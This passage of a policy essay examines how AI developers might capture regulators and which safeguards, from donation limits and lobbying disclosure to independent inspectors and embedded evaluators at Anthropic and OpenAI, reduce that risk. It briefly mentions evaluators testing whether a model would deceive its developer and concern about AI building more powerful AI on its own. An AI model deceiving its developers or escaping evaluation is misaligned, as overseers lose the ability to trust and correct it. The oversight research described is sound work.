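Output fell furthest and inequality rose most in the countries that reformed only partly. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the faster-reforming countries, but the next governments kept nearly all the reforms. By 1994 only Bulgaria's and Slovakia's scores had fallen, from 0.9 to 0.8 on World Bank measures of price reform that run from 0 to 1.

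Leadership changes can't be the whole explanation, since the top two groups had the same number of them but very different results. Hellman says the evidence "cannot support a causal link" between turnover and reform. He also measured economic reform rather than capture.

Milanovic, Hoff and Horowitz (2010), in *Turnover in Power as a Restraint on Investing in Influence*, offer a reason why turnover might deter capture. A firm usually wants a favour that lasts, and a new government may cancel it. In their model, a firm that buys influence gains R in the first period. In the second it gains R again if its patrons stay in power, but loses L if they don't. If p is the probability that the patrons lose power and d is the weight the firm gives to the future, the expected value is

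R + d[(1 − p)R − pL].

Suppose Corvane, the invented phone company, would gain $10 million in each period under the current government but lose $20 million under a new one, and d is 0.9. If p is 0.1, buying influence is worth 10 + 0.9(9 − 2), or $16.3 million. If p is 0.8, it is worth 10 + 0.9(2 − 16), a loss of $2.6 million. Corvane should stop paying once p exceeds about 0.70.

Turnover can also have the opposite effect. Milanovic and colleagues cite research suggesting that politicians who expect to lose office soon may steal as much as they can before they leave.

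The data cover 27 post-communist countries. Countries with more leadership changes by the end of 1995 tended to score higher on a World Bank measure of the rule of law in 2006, with a correlation of 0.71. After controlling for income, war, fuel exports, democracy and years of communist rule, each additional early change was associated with a score 0.28 standard deviations higher.

To better test whether leadership turnover affects the rule of law, Milanovic and colleagues used literacy before communism and the share of people living in cities around 1990 to predict turnover over the whole period. The estimated effect of one change of leadership on the rule of law rose from 0.22 to 0.63. This method works only if, after controls, literacy and urban share affect the rule of law solely through turnover, and the researchers concede that early literacy may reflect other lasting advantages. Their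 study is the best attempt to show cause, but it is far from conclusive and measures the rule of law instead of capture.

For frontier developers, p depends on whether the favour would survive an election, and a company can make that more likely by supporting both parties, as Meta does. Meta can easily afford this, although Milanovic and colleagues thought paying every party could be very costly. The $65 million Meta set aside for state elections is about 0.03% of its roughly $200 billion yearly revenue. Turnover would be a stronger check if the parties disagreed sharply about AI, because a party that had campaigned against the industry would find it harder to do it favours.

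Voters can also decide some questions themselves. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, while opponents elsewhere complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

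The votes show that the richest companies in the world can lose a political contest when the people who bear the costs know about them. Stigler expected voters to ignore policies that cost each of them a few dollars, but a data centre's neighbours can see it and may pay for it every month. The risk from a weak testing rule is spread across everyone, so it is much less likely to prompt a local campaign.

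Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results are a poor guide to towns that didn't vote. A company that loses in one town may be able to build in another. And the measures concerned construction, so they are at most indirect evidence that voters can stop AI developers from shaping the rules on AI models.

### Competition between firms

Hellman and Kaufmann recommend economic competition because it reduces individual firms' market power and, with it, their hold over officials. They contrast Slovenia, Slovakia and the Baltic states, which moved to more competitive markets and politics, with Russia and Ukraine, which did worse.

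Hellman and Kaufmann offer the contrast as an illustration and don't test it. The 1999 index also only partly fits it. Slovenia scored 7 and Estonia 10, but Slovakia scored 24 and Latvia 30, almost as high as Russia and Ukraine at 32 each. The more successful countries also had freer politics and a realistic hope of joining the European Union. Milanovic and colleagues point out that nearly every country eligible for membership had lived under communism for about 45 years, compared with about 70 for nearly all the others. A comparison of so few countries can't separate the effect of competition from the effects of history or the prospect of membership. Hellman and Kaufmann think competition is probably necessary but unlikely to be enough.

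Competition in AI could reduce capture by leaving the leading developers with less rent to protect and by creating companies with a reason to oppose rules that favour their rivals. Open-weight models help with both, because other companies can run and adapt them without the original developer's permission. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field in early December. If a licensing rule let the leading American developers raise their prices, many customers could switch to such a model, provided the rule still allowed it.

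That condition matters because open-weight developers are an obvious target for exclusion. A rule requiring developers to monitor every use of their models, or to be able to withdraw them, would in effect ban the release of weights. Such a rule may have a real safety rationale, since nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. More competition from open-weight models can therefore reduce the risk of capture while increasing the risk that a dangerous model spreads beyond recall.

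Competition does little against corrosive capture, since closed and open-weight developers can all save money if lawmakers drop a testing duty. Fierce competition may even make developers fight the duty harder, because none of them wants to fall several weeks behind a rival. Opposition to dropping the duty would then have to come from outside the industry, or from a developer that expects to gain from stricter rules.

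### Conditions for joining the European Union

In 1993 the European Union's leaders decided that a country wanting to join must have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and a working market economy, and be able to apply EU law. In 1997 the European Commission advised against opening membership talks with Slovakia because of the way Vladimír Mečiar's government was treating its opponents and the country's institutions. After an election the next year, a coalition of his opponents took power, and Slovakia joined in 2004 with seven other post-communist countries.

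Comparing Slovakia before and after the election is more informative than comparing different countries, because its history and industries were the same in both periods. But Mečiar might have lost even without the EU's refusal. Across the region, the EU chose its members partly for the quality of their institutions, so it is difficult to credit accession with improving them.

The EU's power weakened once the countries had joined, because it has no procedure for expelling a member. It can suspend a government's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty, but only after every other member government agrees that the breach is serious and persistent. For years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other. *State Capture and Inequality* (David-Barrett, 2021) criticises the EU for responding very slowly as Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán weakened his country's democratic institutions.

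EU rules restricted what Orbán's government could write into its procurement law. David-Barrett suggests that this may be why the government manipulated contracts mainly when carrying them out, and disabled the institutions that could hold it to account. An outside rule can therefore shift favouritism to a stage where it is less visible.

Withholding money had more effect. In 2023 Hungary passed judicial reforms that released about €10 billion in EU funds. But Orbán never met all the conditions, and Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) puts the amount still blocked in June 2026 at €16 billion. Because the reforms followed a specific demand tied to funding, they are fairly good evidence that the conditions changed particular laws, but no evidence that conditions could remove a government willing to give up the money to keep power.

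No international body can offer the American or Chinese government anything as valuable as EU membership was to Slovakia. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it offered no comparable reward. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

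The alerts could still be useful, because one captured regulator can't conceal an incident that a developer has reported to several governments. But a government or company that dislikes the promises can decline to join, as several of the most important ones did.

Access to a large market is the nearest equivalent to accession. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act or restrict its models in 27 countries. This power lasts longer than the power accession gives, because a developer needs access every year and the EU can still withdraw it after granting it. However, it works on companies, not on the government they may have captured. The EU can require OpenAI to document a model it sells in Europe, but it can't stop the US Congress from exempting the same model from US rules.

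Developers can also resist regulation. They lobbied over the EU's Code of Practice, and in 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules. Control over advanced chips may be a stronger check, but it belongs largely to the US government, which is a main target of the lobbying.

### Exposure and inquiry

In South Africa, press exposure and officials' resistance helped stop capture before anyone had reformed the rules. Journalists published a huge leak of the Gupta family's emails in 2017, and Zuma lost the leadership of his party that December. David-Barrett also credits Zuma's finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, who openly opposed the nuclear deal with Russia, and the courts, which later declared the deal invalid because the government hadn't followed due process.

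Punishing those responsible has been much harder. The Constitutional Court jailed Zuma in 2021, but only for refusing to testify to the Zondo Commission. More than 350 people died in the unrest that followed. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers. The same year, a South African court struck off its roll a major case about the electricity company Eskom because prosecutors had taken too long. By the end of 2024, two and a half years after the commission finished its report, no court had convicted Zuma or any of the Gupta brothers of corruption.

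Companies faced consequences sooner than politicians did. The Swiss engineering firm ABB agreed in 2022 to pay about 2.5 billion rand over its Eskom contracts, and the consultancy McKinsey agreed in 2024 to pay more than $120 million to settle American and South African cases. Parliament also gave the prosecuting authority a permanent anti-corruption unit and passed a new procurement law in 2024. In that year's election, Zuma's former party lost the majority it had held since 1994, although unemployment and power cuts gave voters other reasons to abandon it.

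Hellman and Kaufmann had told the commission that prosecutions without institutional reform have been less successful elsewhere. Brazil shows how fragile prosecutions can be. Investigators used plea agreements to uncover a network in which the construction company Odebrecht paid officials and politicians for overpriced contracts. The country then banned corporate donations, but David-Barrett notes that many employees of the same company then gave to the same candidates. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled former president Lula's convictions and found that the judge who first convicted him had been biased. In 2023 one of its justices threw out evidence from Odebrecht's settlement.

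These are case histories, so they can't show how often exposure works. In South Africa, the sequence of events makes it plausible that publicity helped end the Guptas' power. The evidence that the inquiry made later capture less likely is weaker, because some of the main reforms are recent and no one can observe what would have happened without them.

The press has already exposed parts of the campaign over American AI laws, including the draft executive order on preemption. But some publishers now earn money from developers. OpenAI pays News Corp, Axel Springer and the Financial Times to use their journalism, while The New York Times has sued OpenAI. The payments don't show that any newspaper has softened its coverage. To test for that, an observer could compare how often publishers with and without such deals investigate developers.

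Courts can obtain documents that journalists can't. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case against Meta released internal messages in which employees discussed training the company's models on a pirated library. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Neither case was about lobbying, but both show that AI developers are subject to general law.

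Courts are much less useful against a lawful exemption. If Congress decides that developers don't have to report accidents, a person harmed by one may have no legal duty to sue over and no documents to use as evidence. Courts also usually act only after somebody brings a case, which may take years.

Nobody has held an inquiry like the Zondo Commission into AI policy. After the November elections, Democrats will run the congressional committees from January 2027 and could demand records of who worked on the executive order, but a committee investigating the other party's president would have a political stake in the findings. The Zondo Commission had more credibility because the chief justice, not a politician, chose the judge who led it.

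### Hungary's decline and the 2026 election

Hungary seemed to have the right protections against capture. It had one of the lowest capture scores in 1999. Voters replaced the government with one of a different ideology four times between 1990 and 2002. Milanovic and colleagues cite research that praised its civil service and courts for their independence from the ruling party. Hungary had also met the EU's conditions.

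In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to change the constitution. The party lowered the retirement age for judges and removed András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, who had defended judicial independence. Fair Observer reports that the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2016, five years after his dismissal. New electoral rules helped Fidesz keep two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45% of the vote. In 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and state advertising helped pay for loyal coverage.

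This was mostly capture by the state, since Orbán could enrich or ruin the businesspeople around him. It shows that the studies of turnover don't guarantee that changes of government will prevent capture. Four changes of government may have discouraged firms from buying favours in the 1990s, but they couldn't protect the courts from a party that had the votes to rewrite the constitution.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in power. Priebus (2026) describes how Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats despite biased media, a governing party that drew heavily on state resources, and an electoral system designed to favour incumbents. The result shows that voters can defeat a government that has captured the state even when the election is tilted in its favour, though one election can't show which of the voters' complaints decided it.

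The size of Magyar's majority mattered as much as his victory, because Fidesz had put many of its rules into laws that only a two-thirds vote could change. With 55% of the seats, he could have formed a government but not changed those laws. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the two-thirds majority and high public trust let the new government move quickly to dismantle Orbán's system.

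Hungary's parliament voted in July on a National Asset Recovery and Protection Office. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026) says the office can investigate suspected misuse of public assets, sue to recover them, and refer cases for criminal investigation. Euronews' *Ungarn* (2026) reports that by December the head of the office was warning that "nobody is immune". In August Tisza nominated Baka for president.

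The same majority could also do harm. Visegrad Insight's *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) asks whether Magyar might break the rule of law while restoring it. Social Europe describes three conflicting aims: reversing the damage quickly, preventing a populist comeback and respecting constitutional norms. If Magyar waits for Orbán's appointees to leave, they can obstruct him, but if he removes them by rewriting the constitution, he sets a precedent for the next government. In May, OSW (2026) thought he was more likely to keep a strong central government and an active state role in the economy, with better oversight, than to dismantle the whole system. After seven months of his government, it is too early to know. Center for American Progress' *Hungary After Orbán* sensibly proposes testing whether the new system would be hard for any leader to capture again.

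Nothing in American AI policy resembles the capture of a whole state, but as in Hungary, rules made by a captor can outlast the captor if repealing them takes more votes than winning an election provides. Repealing a federal law that blocked state AI rules would normally take 60 Senate votes and the president's signature. A company might therefore need to win such a law only once, while its opponents would need a large majority to repeal it.

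Until Congress passes such a law, states can make their own AI rules. Each state's voters elect their own government, so a developer that wins over the White House still has to deal with California and New York. That is an advantage over Hungary, where few institutions outside Orbán's control had much power after 2010. Budapest was one exception, but after the opposition won the city in 2019, the national government took a growing share of its money. Trump's order on AI uses federal broadband funds to put similar pressure on states, although a state can challenge the order in courts that neither party fully controls.

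States are vulnerable to capture too. Dozens of them offer tax breaks to attract data centres, and a governor who wants a large project may hesitate to sign a strict AI law. State races are also much cheaper to influence than Senate campaigns. Rivalry between governments reduces capture only if some are willing to refuse the investment.

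## Rules and public institutions that reduce capture

Rules on donations, meetings, jobs and contracts apply all the time, whereas voters and courts can stop a captured decision only when it comes before them. Hellman and Kaufmann see capture as a failure of institutions, so they recommended such rules to the South African commission and warned about prosecutions without reform. If a court jails a corrupt minister and nothing else changes, the next minister has the same opportunities. But they gave no measured effects for their recommendations, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

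### Limits on donations and public funding of campaigns

A donation limit should keep politicians from owing favors to any single donor. Lithuania banned corporate donations in 2012. The economist Audinga Baltrunaite found that firms that had donated before the ban became about five percentage points less likely to win a public tender afterward, relative to firms that had not donated. In Colombia, where larger municipalities have looser limits, Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz compared municipalities just above and just below the size at which the limit changes. Where limits were looser, the winning candidate's donors got more public contracts, and those contracts more often ran late or over budget. Both studies concern contracts rather than laws, but they are good evidence of causation because they compare similar firms or towns under different rules.

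Donors look for ways around a limit, as when Brazilian companies' employees gave to the candidates their employers could no longer fund. Donors in the United States seldom need such workarounds. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government can't limit companies' independent election spending, and an appeals court then struck down limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently, which together made super PACs possible. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. Federal contractors may not give to super PACs, but their executives may give personally.

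Public funding avoids the constitutional problem by adding money instead of restricting it. Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers to give to city candidates. Griffith and Noonen estimated that the programme raised the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%, and that incumbents did worse. They did not measure whether the city's policies changed. Companies could still spend independently, and in 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee that backed seven council candidates, only two of whom won.

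Matching small donations with public money is difficult at the scale of AI political spending. New York City matches small donations to city candidates at up to eight to one, so a resident's $100 can become $900. If congressional elections had the same scheme, with no cap on the total, a candidate would need 9,000 donors giving $100 each to equal the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. Hellman and Kaufmann also warn against designing subsidies that favour incumbents, who usually write the rules.

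### Disclosure of lobbying and meetings

Disclosure lets rivals, journalists and voters find out about a lobbyist's request in time to answer it, though it doesn't stop anyone from lobbying. Since 2015, Irish lobbyists have had to report three times a year which officials they contacted, on what subject, and what result they wanted. American filings leave out the officials' names and what the lobbyist asked for.

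The evidence that disclosure reduces capture is mostly correlational. Djankov and co-authors collected the rules on politicians' financial disclosures in 175 countries. Countries that published the disclosures had less corruption, while disclosure only to parliament made no apparent difference. Countries with a free press are also more likely to publish, so a free press may explain some of the difference.

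People can avoid lobbying registers by staying outside the definition of a lobbyist. After Congress tightened the American rules in 2007, the number of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 to under 12,000 in ten years, partly because some people kept doing similar work as "strategic advisers". In 2020 the former British prime minister David Cameron texted ministers on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him. He did not have to register because the British register covered only consultants who lobbied for clients. The Treasury refused Greensill's main request, and the public learned of the messages only after the company collapsed.

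A register for AI policy should cover chief executives and other staff as well as hired lobbyists. Each entry should list the official contacted and the clause discussed, include any wording the company proposed, and be published before the vote or the end of the consultation. A law that Arizona voters approved in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to name the original source of large donations, even if the money passed through a nonprofit. Adopting the same rule elsewhere would show who funds the nonprofit arms of the AI networks.

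### Cooling-off periods and recusal

A cooling-off period bars former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, or from taking certain jobs, for a year or more. Recusal keeps serving officials out of decisions in which they have a stake. There is good evidence that officials sometimes favor future employers, but the prospect of a private job can also make them tougher. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. DeHaan and co-authors found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had tended to enforce the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill.

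Evidence on the remedy is thinner, and officials can get around it in several ways. The simplest is to wait. Cameron joined Greensill in 2018, just after his two-year restriction ended. In 2020 Michael D'Arcy quit politics to run an investment industry association, within months of leaving his post as Irish junior finance minister. The law required him to get permission for any lobbying in his first year out of office, but set no penalty for breaking this rule. Ireland added fines and temporary lobbying bans in 2023.

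When Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, Britain's advisory committee on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government or advise on British policy for two years after leaving office. The restriction ended in July 2026, and the committee never had the power to punish a breach.

American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company on a particular contract or investigation that they handled in government, but the ban doesn't generally cover rule-making. This gap matters for capture because a person who drafted a testing standard for AI models could later argue a developer's case on the same standard, after waiting at most a year if the post was senior. Extending the ban to rules that a person helped to write would close the gap without stopping engineers from returning to the industry. A ban on all jobs with developers would be riskier,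 since it could discourage people with the scarcest skills from working for the government.

For people who move from industry into government, the main safeguards are selling their shares and staying out of decisions about their former employer. These fail if officials can waive them easily, as the White House did for David Sacks. Hellman and Kaufmann recommend an independent body that can force an offending official to resign or change posts.

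### Open procurement and Ukraine's ProZorro

After Ukrainians forced President Viktor Yanukovych from power in 2014, volunteers and reformers built ProZorro, an online system for public purchases. An agency posts what it wants to buy, and bidders compete in a three-round auction, where they can cut their prices after seeing the others' offers. Afterwards, anyone can read all the bids and the contract. From August 2016, nearly all public buyers had to use it. A linked website, Dozorro, lets suppliers and citizens report suspicious tenders.

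Ukrainian officials have often reported savings of around 10%, but that figure compares the final price with the price the buyer expected. If software is worth $85,000, an official budgets $100,000 and the winner charges $90,000, the system would record a saving of $10,000 although the public overpaid by $5,000. Comparing prices from before and after the reform is also hard, since earlier records were poor and prices in Ukraine rose by more than 40% in 2015 alone.

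Better evidence comes from India and Indonesia, where regions introduced electronic procurement at different times. Lewis-Faupel and co-authors found no fall in prices, but road quality improved in India and project delays fell in Indonesia. Winning bidders also came from outside the region more often. In Europe, Bauhr and co-authors found that publishing information before bidding reduced single-bidder contracts much more than publishing it afterwards, probably because competitors could still act on it.

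Ukrainian buyers found ways around ProZorro. Some split a large purchase into contracts too small to require an auction. Larger tenders originally required at least two bidders, but a favoured company could meet that rule by having a friendly firm submit a losing bid. The largest gap was in military purchasing. In January 2023 a journalist revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to buy eggs for soldiers at 17 hryvnias each, more than twice the price in Kyiv's shops. The contract had been secret because of the war. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament required the ministry to publish prices for purchases other than weapons.

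Many of the most valuable AI contracts will be secret, but parts of them need not be. A defence ministry can usually publish the price, the number of bidders and the reason for limiting competition without revealing how it will use a model. Reviewers with security clearance could check the rest. Hellman and Kaufmann advise separating the officials who plan purchases from those who enforce the contracts, and avoiding clauses that compensate a company whenever government action reduces its income. In an AI contract, such a clause could make the public pay a developer's costs from a new safety rule.

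### Paying someone to oppose the industry

American states regulate the prices of monopoly electricity companies through rate cases, in which a commission hears evidence and decides what the company may charge. Each household has too little at stake to hire an expert, so from the 1970s onwards most states set up a consumer advocate, a public office with lawyers and economists who argue for lower bills. California also makes companies pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a decision.

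Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found that utility commissions allowed electricity companies lower profits in states with a consumer advocate. Those states may already have had angrier consumers or tougher commissioners, so the advocates may not have caused the whole difference. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's consumer advocate accounted for about three-quarters of the value of the state's rate reductions over several decades. Companies got looser accounting rules in return, and the commission might have ordered some of the cuts anyway.

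A legislature can weaken a consumer advocate by cutting its budget, and a company can bypass one by secretly funding a politician. Both happened in Ohio. In 2011 the legislature cut the advocate's budget by about half. In 2019, over the advocate's objections, it passed a law that required customers to pay more than $1 billion to support two nuclear plants. The plants' former parent company, FirstEnergy, had secretly put about $60 million into a nonprofit controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering in 2023, after the legislature had repealed the nuclear subsidy. The advocate could make its case in public but couldn't counter a secret payment, so this safeguard also needs disclosure of political money.

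An AI advocate would answer developers' claims in rule-making and in the drafting of standards. With four analysts, it could check the 2,000-page submission from Tavrin, the invented developer, in 20 working days instead of the 80 a lone analyst would need. A small levy on large developers could fund the office, provided they had no say in its budget or appointments. Deciding whom the office would represent is harder, because the public disagrees about AI, whereas electricity customers mostly want lower bills and a reliable supply. The office could start with a narrower job, such as checking developers' factual claims.

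### Public inspectors and who pays them

Officials with a legal right to inspect a developer depend less on its goodwill. The US government employs resident inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The small budgets of most public AI institutes limit how far they could use such a power.

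Even government inspectors can be lenient. Agarwal and co-authors studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns inspecting on a schedule set by law. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed this partly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. If two authorities took turns inspecting AI companies, comparing their findings could reveal similar leniency.

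The best evidence on private inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with the state's regulator. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, and 29% of readings for one major air pollutant falsely showed that a plant met the standard. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

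The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Checking a chimney is much easier than checking whether a model would deceive its developer, and a second AI evaluator may disagree with the first in good faith. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that an inspector's results can depend on who chooses and pays the inspector.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI gave their evaluators

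Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026, on terms the companies negotiated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six staff have company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for three of the arrangements differ considerably:

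| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, covering released models only |
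| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Anthropic also decides whether material falls into a category that it may redact. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. These categories turned out to cover a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help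 other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which of them rested on hidden evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

OpenAI keeps more control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on any further access and sees the report before publication. OpenAI's protocols also let it ask assessors to delay publication. Assessors can't publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because outsiders can't test those models themselves, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

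Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

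The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter anyone with a serious complaint. OpenAI replied that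 no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Evaluators also differ in whether they take payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR has in the past refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free access to models. Accenture, a consultancy that evaluates Anthropic's models, takes payment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much business at stake has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

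Refusing payment doesn't remove every tie. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. That objection is more serious because more careful hiring wouldn't solve it. In METR's favour, its November report was uncomfortable reading for the industry. According to NPR, it raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

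### Licensed private regulators

Ball proposes something between a public inspector and an invited evaluator. The government would license several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. That body would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) by people harmed when a customer misused its model. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

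The case for competing private bodies is partly practical. They can pay engineers more than a government can and change their tests faster than an agency can change a rule. They could try different methods, so one mistaken standard wouldn't bind the whole industry. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. A developer would find it harder to capture several bodies than a single regulator.

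A developer that can choose its overseer doesn't need to capture every overseer, because it can join the most lenient. Suppose three developers, including Tavrin, each pay a licensed body $5 million a year. If the body fails Tavrin and Tavrin leaves, the body loses a third of its income. Bennett and co-authors found this kind of pressure in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Before the financial crisis, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that office.

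Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the private bodies. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger safeguard, in which the government assigns each developer to a body and pays all the bodies from a common fund. Developers would then lose most of their choice of body, and that choice is part of why the scheme appeals to them. The protection from lawsuits would be a valuable privilege for a few firms, and it would end many of the cases in which a court can force a developer to hand over documents. To limit these problems, a legislature could grant the protection for a few years at a time and withdraw it from any developer that misled its overseer.

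### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know first that a company has misled officials. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, more than the securities regulator or the auditors. They exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or been pushed aside.

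Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the people who use it informed. An outside contractor, or a sales employee who overheard the same facts, would have to rely on weaker general laws.

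The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. American federal law protects people who report securities fraud, and protects employees of listed companies more fully, so an AI developer's staff gain some protection when the company lists its shares. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would give nationwide protection to AI staff and contractors who report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

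Companies can discourage disclosure through contracts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A wider gap is that SB 53 may not protect an employee who reveals that the company privately wrote a harmful exemption, because this may be lawful and not dangerous enough to qualify. To cover such cases, a law could protect staff who give legislators evidence that the company knowingly misled them.

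### Which safeguards to adopt first

The safeguards below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that they work, so a low rank may only mean that nobody has tested the safeguard well.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspectors whom the inspected firm doesn't choose or pay | A randomised experiment, on pollution | Legislatures, or developers through a common fund |
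| 2 | Limits on corporate donations | Natural experiments, on public contracts | Legislatures, but US courts block the most important limits |
| 3 | Open procurement | Regions that adopted it at different times | Governments, for their own purchases |
| 4 | Funded consumer advocates | Comparisons between US states | Legislatures |
| 5 | Whistleblower protection and rewards | Records of exposed frauds | Legislatures, including those of single states |
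| 6 | Public funding of campaigns | One city's elections, with no measure of policy | Cities, states and voters |
| 7 | Disclosure of lobbying and meetings | Correlations between countries | Ministers, legislatures and voters |
| 8 | Cooling-off periods and recusal | Better on the problem than on the remedy | Ministers, agencies and legislatures |

The table omits the embedded evaluators because they are too new to judge, and Ball's licensed regulators because nobody has tried them on frontier AI.

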